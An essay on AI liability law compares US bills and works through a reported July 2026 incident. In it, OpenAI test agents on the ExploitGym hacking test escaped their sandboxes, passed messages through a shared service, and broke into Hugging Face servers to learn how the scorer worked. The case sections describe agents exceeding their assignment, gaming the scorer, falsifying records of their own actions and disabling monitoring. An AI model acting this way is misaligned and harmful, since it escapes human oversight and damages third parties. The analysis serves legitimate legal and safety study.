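| Proposal | What it requires | Who checks | What it adds for victims | The warehouse owner's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | No liability rule reported | Ordinary negligence |
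| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Independent verifiers | No liability rule reported | Ordinary negligence, with the approval as evidence for Larkfield |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government-set safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developer liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Probably succeeds |
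| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | No testing program reported | Courts, after an accident | Developer liability even if the company took reasonable care | Probably succeeds |

Hashim and colleagues compare the first three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They report no compliance defense in any of them. If the final laws contain none, American courts will probably treat compliance as evidence of care, as they usually do.

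Under the MONITOR Act, that is less secure than it sounds. A company whose model the government had approved would argue, as Medtronic did in *Riegel*, that a jury may not second-guess the approval. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the July FRONTIER Act, which ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized for preempting state safeguards. But a general clause in favor of the states may not be enough to protect tort suits. In *Geier*, a clause preserving tort claims did not save the suit, because the airbag rule was more than a minimum. A drafter who wants to keep the residual duty should preserve tort claims by name and state that the federal standard is only a minimum.

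The SAFE AI Act's sponsors come close to saying this. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. It is the only one of the three to combine government-set standards with new liability. The standards would address disasters that no developer could pay for, and the liability would cover strangers hurt in ways the standards missed. Its main practical weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

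The CLAIM Act would leave prevention to developers and make them pay if they fail. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue. Concentrating on third parties makes sense because they did not choose to use the product. Congress preserved the claims of people on the ground for the same reason when it protected aircraft makers. The warehouse owner, unlike the grocery chain, never chose to use Larkfield's agent.

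A legislature could enact the CLAIM Act together with any of the other three, since strict liability for injuries to strangers doesn't prevent a regulator from requiring tests. Under both laws, a developer that passed the tests could release its model and avoid fines, but it would still have to pay for injuries the model caused to strangers. All four proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

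## A worked case: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Larkfield is invented, but a very similar accident happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI has published a long account of the break-in and let outside researchers study the agents' records, so much of the evidence is public.

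### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which a model must turn a software weakness into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, as testers normally do. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells. Most of the damage came from a more persistent research model the company never intended to release.

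Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but some that got stuck found that they could leave messages for other agents in the software service.

The fullest study of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

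The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could apparently have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding the solutions to the tasks. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

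Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code and some private data. They also broke into a system run by a customer of another cloud company, and used a stranger's account on a third service to store material for the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

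### The warnings before the attack

A negligence case would depend heavily on what OpenAI knew beforehand. OpenAI gives these dates:

- **May 26.** At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27.** A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
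- **July 5.** After heavy agent activity had knocked the service offline, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness they had found.
- **July 7.** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

The company adds that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. OpenAI also reports that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

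This timeline comes from OpenAI alone. METR agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards were effective or how well it investigated the incident. The dates are probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent facts that hurt it, but OpenAI may have left out other damaging facts.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits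 from them, according to Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. It also states that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

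These allegations are much closer to ordinary carelessness combined with deception than to breach of a safety rule. SB 53 is not among the laws listed on the first page. A safety rule could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The nuisance claim does not require a broken rule, because a court decides whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, much as a jury does in a negligence case.

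OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Neither point explains why the tests continued after June 27. OpenAI comes closer to a defense in its technical report, where it attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and stresses that the agents used previously unknown software flaws. But it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

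Four nonprofits filed a separate suit the same month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack but, like California's suit, does not seek damages for Hugging Face. To see how a fault rule would work here, suppose Hugging Face itself sued OpenAI for negligence to recover the cost of the break-in.

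### Whether OpenAI broke a safety rule

SB 53 was in force in July and applied to models under development. It required OpenAI to report critical incidents, follow its published safety framework and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it did not specify how to build a sandbox or when to stop a test. New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect.

The duty to report incidents probably did not apply. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring.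 The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. They considered each of these conditions uncertain in this case, and the increase in risk the hardest to show.

They were writing in July, before METR reported that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The report makes deception easier to argue, although the falsifications METR found were small trials and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, so a court would need to know which logs each was describing.

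Even if OpenAI had to report the events behind the June 27 alert, Hugging Face would struggle to show that a missing report caused its losses. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, the day after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, early enough for a warning to be useful, but it was not in force.

The framework is a more promising basis for a claim. California alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." An internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework that SB 53 requires a company to follow. Hugging Face would have to identify a particular promise in the framework about testing or containment and prove that OpenAI broke it.

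State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his would have covered the incident. That bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An auditor might have asked why agents in separate sandboxes could leave each other messages. The shutdown requirement would probably have made less difference, since the staff considered stopping the test on June 27 and decided against it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the attack it has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

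### Whether the rule covers a break-in at another company

Even if Hugging Face proved a broken promise, it would still have to show that SB 53 was meant to prevent this kind of accident. As in the hypothetical break-in during testing, the agents' conduct fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far below its thresholds.

Hugging Face would argue that it was the victim of a catastrophic risk that happened to do limited damage. The known facts partly support this. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access in several of the company's computing clusters. They also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to its contents, but that change never reached the working product. Many other companies rely on Hugging Face, so tampering that reached the product could have spread widely.

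OpenAI would reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and moved on from Hugging Face when they found little that helped. METR did observe activity falling off on July 12, partly for that reason and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. The investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. That is probably the most important unknown on this point. A judge might well decide that the law does not cover a loss of this size.

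### What OpenAI could claim for following its framework

OpenAI could say that it was doing what a safety framework is for, measuring a dangerous ability before deciding what protections a model needed, and that it had to switch off some safeguards to measure that ability properly. It could also show that it used sandboxes, blocked direct internet access and repaired the software service before resuming the tests.

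In an ordinary negligence case, a jury would hear all of this. The repairs are relevant to whether OpenAI contained its agents carefully. The decision to run ExploitGym is much less relevant, since OpenAI could have had excellent reasons to run it and still have contained the agents carelessly. Following the framework would therefore help OpenAI mainly to the extent that the framework dealt with containment and the company did what it promised.

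### Whether the residual duty reaches the conduct

Under the residual duty of care, Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable developer would have stopped the test on June 27, or at least kept it stopped after July 5 until someone understood how the agents were communicating. Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape and attack another company. That was fair in July, but the later timeline makes it less persuasive. By July 7, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and had found the service under hostile control. They did not have to predict which flaw the agents would use next, or that Hugging Face would be the target.

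OpenAI's best answer is that when its staff found a serious problem, they fixed the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's maker. A jury could find that reasonable for people who did not yet know what the agents could do. California law rules out the defense that the agents acted by themselves, but OpenAI could ask the jury to assign part of the blame to Hugging Face, whose servers had flaws that the agents exploited.

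California's rules of evidence would also keep Hugging Face from using OpenAI's new monitoring system to prove that OpenAI had been negligent. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason to put off repairs. Hugging Face would instead have to use earlier evidence to show that a careful developer would already have been monitoring its tests this way.

Hugging Face could find it harder to show the right kind of loss than to show a lack of care. California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would need to show that the agents damaged its property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over unwanted emails because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor interfered with how they worked. Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel did, because the agents took control of its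 servers and changed things on them. But a court might still treat some of its costs, such as the forensic work, as purely financial losses.

### The same break-in under four regimes

The table assumes that Hugging Face's losses are of a kind the law recognizes. "Full safe harbor" means immunity for a developer that published a safety framework and followed it, unless it acted recklessly.

| Regime | Likely result for Hugging Face | What the result depends on |
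|---|---|---|
| Breach-only fault | Loses | An unproven allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies |
| Residual duty of care | Has a good chance of winning | The warnings in OpenAI's own account, and a jury's view of its response |
| Full safe harbor | Probably loses | Whether OpenAI can show that it followed its framework, which is disputed |
| Strict liability | Wins | OpenAI's acknowledgment that its agents did it |

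Under breach-only fault, a developer in OpenAI's position would have had little legal reason to stop the test in June. Its lawyers would have advised it to file the required reports and leave specific promises about sandboxes out of its framework. It would have had a practical reason to contain its agents, since they had also disrupted its own systems, but that reason was not enough for OpenAI.

A residual duty gives a developer a financial reason to heed the warnings. Suppose that pausing the tests for two weeks would have cost $1 million and prevented $5 million in expected harm to outsiders. A developer that cared only about money would pause them if it expected at least a 20 percent chance of being held liable. With a record like this one, the chance would be well above that.

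The same duty gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers in after an accident, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Silence might not have protected OpenAI for long in this case, because Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's software service in its own investigation.

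The full safe harbor differs from breach-only fault mainly in who has to prove what. OpenAI would have to show that it followed its framework, so it would keep much better records of compliance, but it wouldn't necessarily build a better sandbox. Hugging Face could try to prove recklessness from the decision on June 27, but the repairs in July make that difficult. A better safe harbor would protect a developer only if outsiders had tried and failed to break out of the sandbox before it switched off a model's safeguards. Outsiders who made a serious attempt might have found the way out through the software service.

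Under strict liability, nobody would have to decide whether the on-call staff made a reasonable choice. OpenAI would pay for the harm, and in this case it could afford to. A developer that expected to pay for every escape would isolate its agents whenever isolation cost less than the harm it prevented.

Strict liability could also discourage the tests themselves if it covered only accidents during testing. Suppose a hacking test costs $1 million, creates $2 million in expected harm to outsiders while it runs, and prevents $6 million in harm after the model's release. Society gains from the test, because

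1 + 2 < 6.

If the developer pays for all harm, before and after release, it runs the test. If it pays for every accident in testing but expects to pay for only 40 percent of the harm after release, the test saves it $2.4 million and costs it $3 million, so it would release the model without finding out how well the model can hack. A legislature that makes developers strictly liable for escaped agents should therefore also make them liable for enough of the harm caused by the models they sell, or require the tests by law.
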